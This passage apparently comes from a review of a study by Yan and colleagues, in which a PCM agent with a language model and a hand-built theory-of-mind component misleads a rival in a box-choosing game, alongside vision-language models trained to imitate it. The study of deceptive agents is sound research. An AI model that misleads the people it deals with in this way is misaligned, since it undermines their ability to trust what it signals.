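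The PCM agent with a language model did change with the order. At order 0 its rival usually chose the box that the agent's movements and gaze pointed to, and at order 1 the rival tended to choose the other one. Yan and colleagues conclude that explicitly connecting beliefs to actions is sufficient for this task. It may not be necessary, since they tested no large models, and they built the theory-of-mind component into the PCM agent by hand. It is also unclear how the agent misled its rival, because even at order 1 the agent's movements and gaze pointed mostly towards the reward. When Yan and colleagues trained two of the vision-language models to imitate the PCM agent's individual moves, both got worse at cooperating, and neither learned to send consistent signals.
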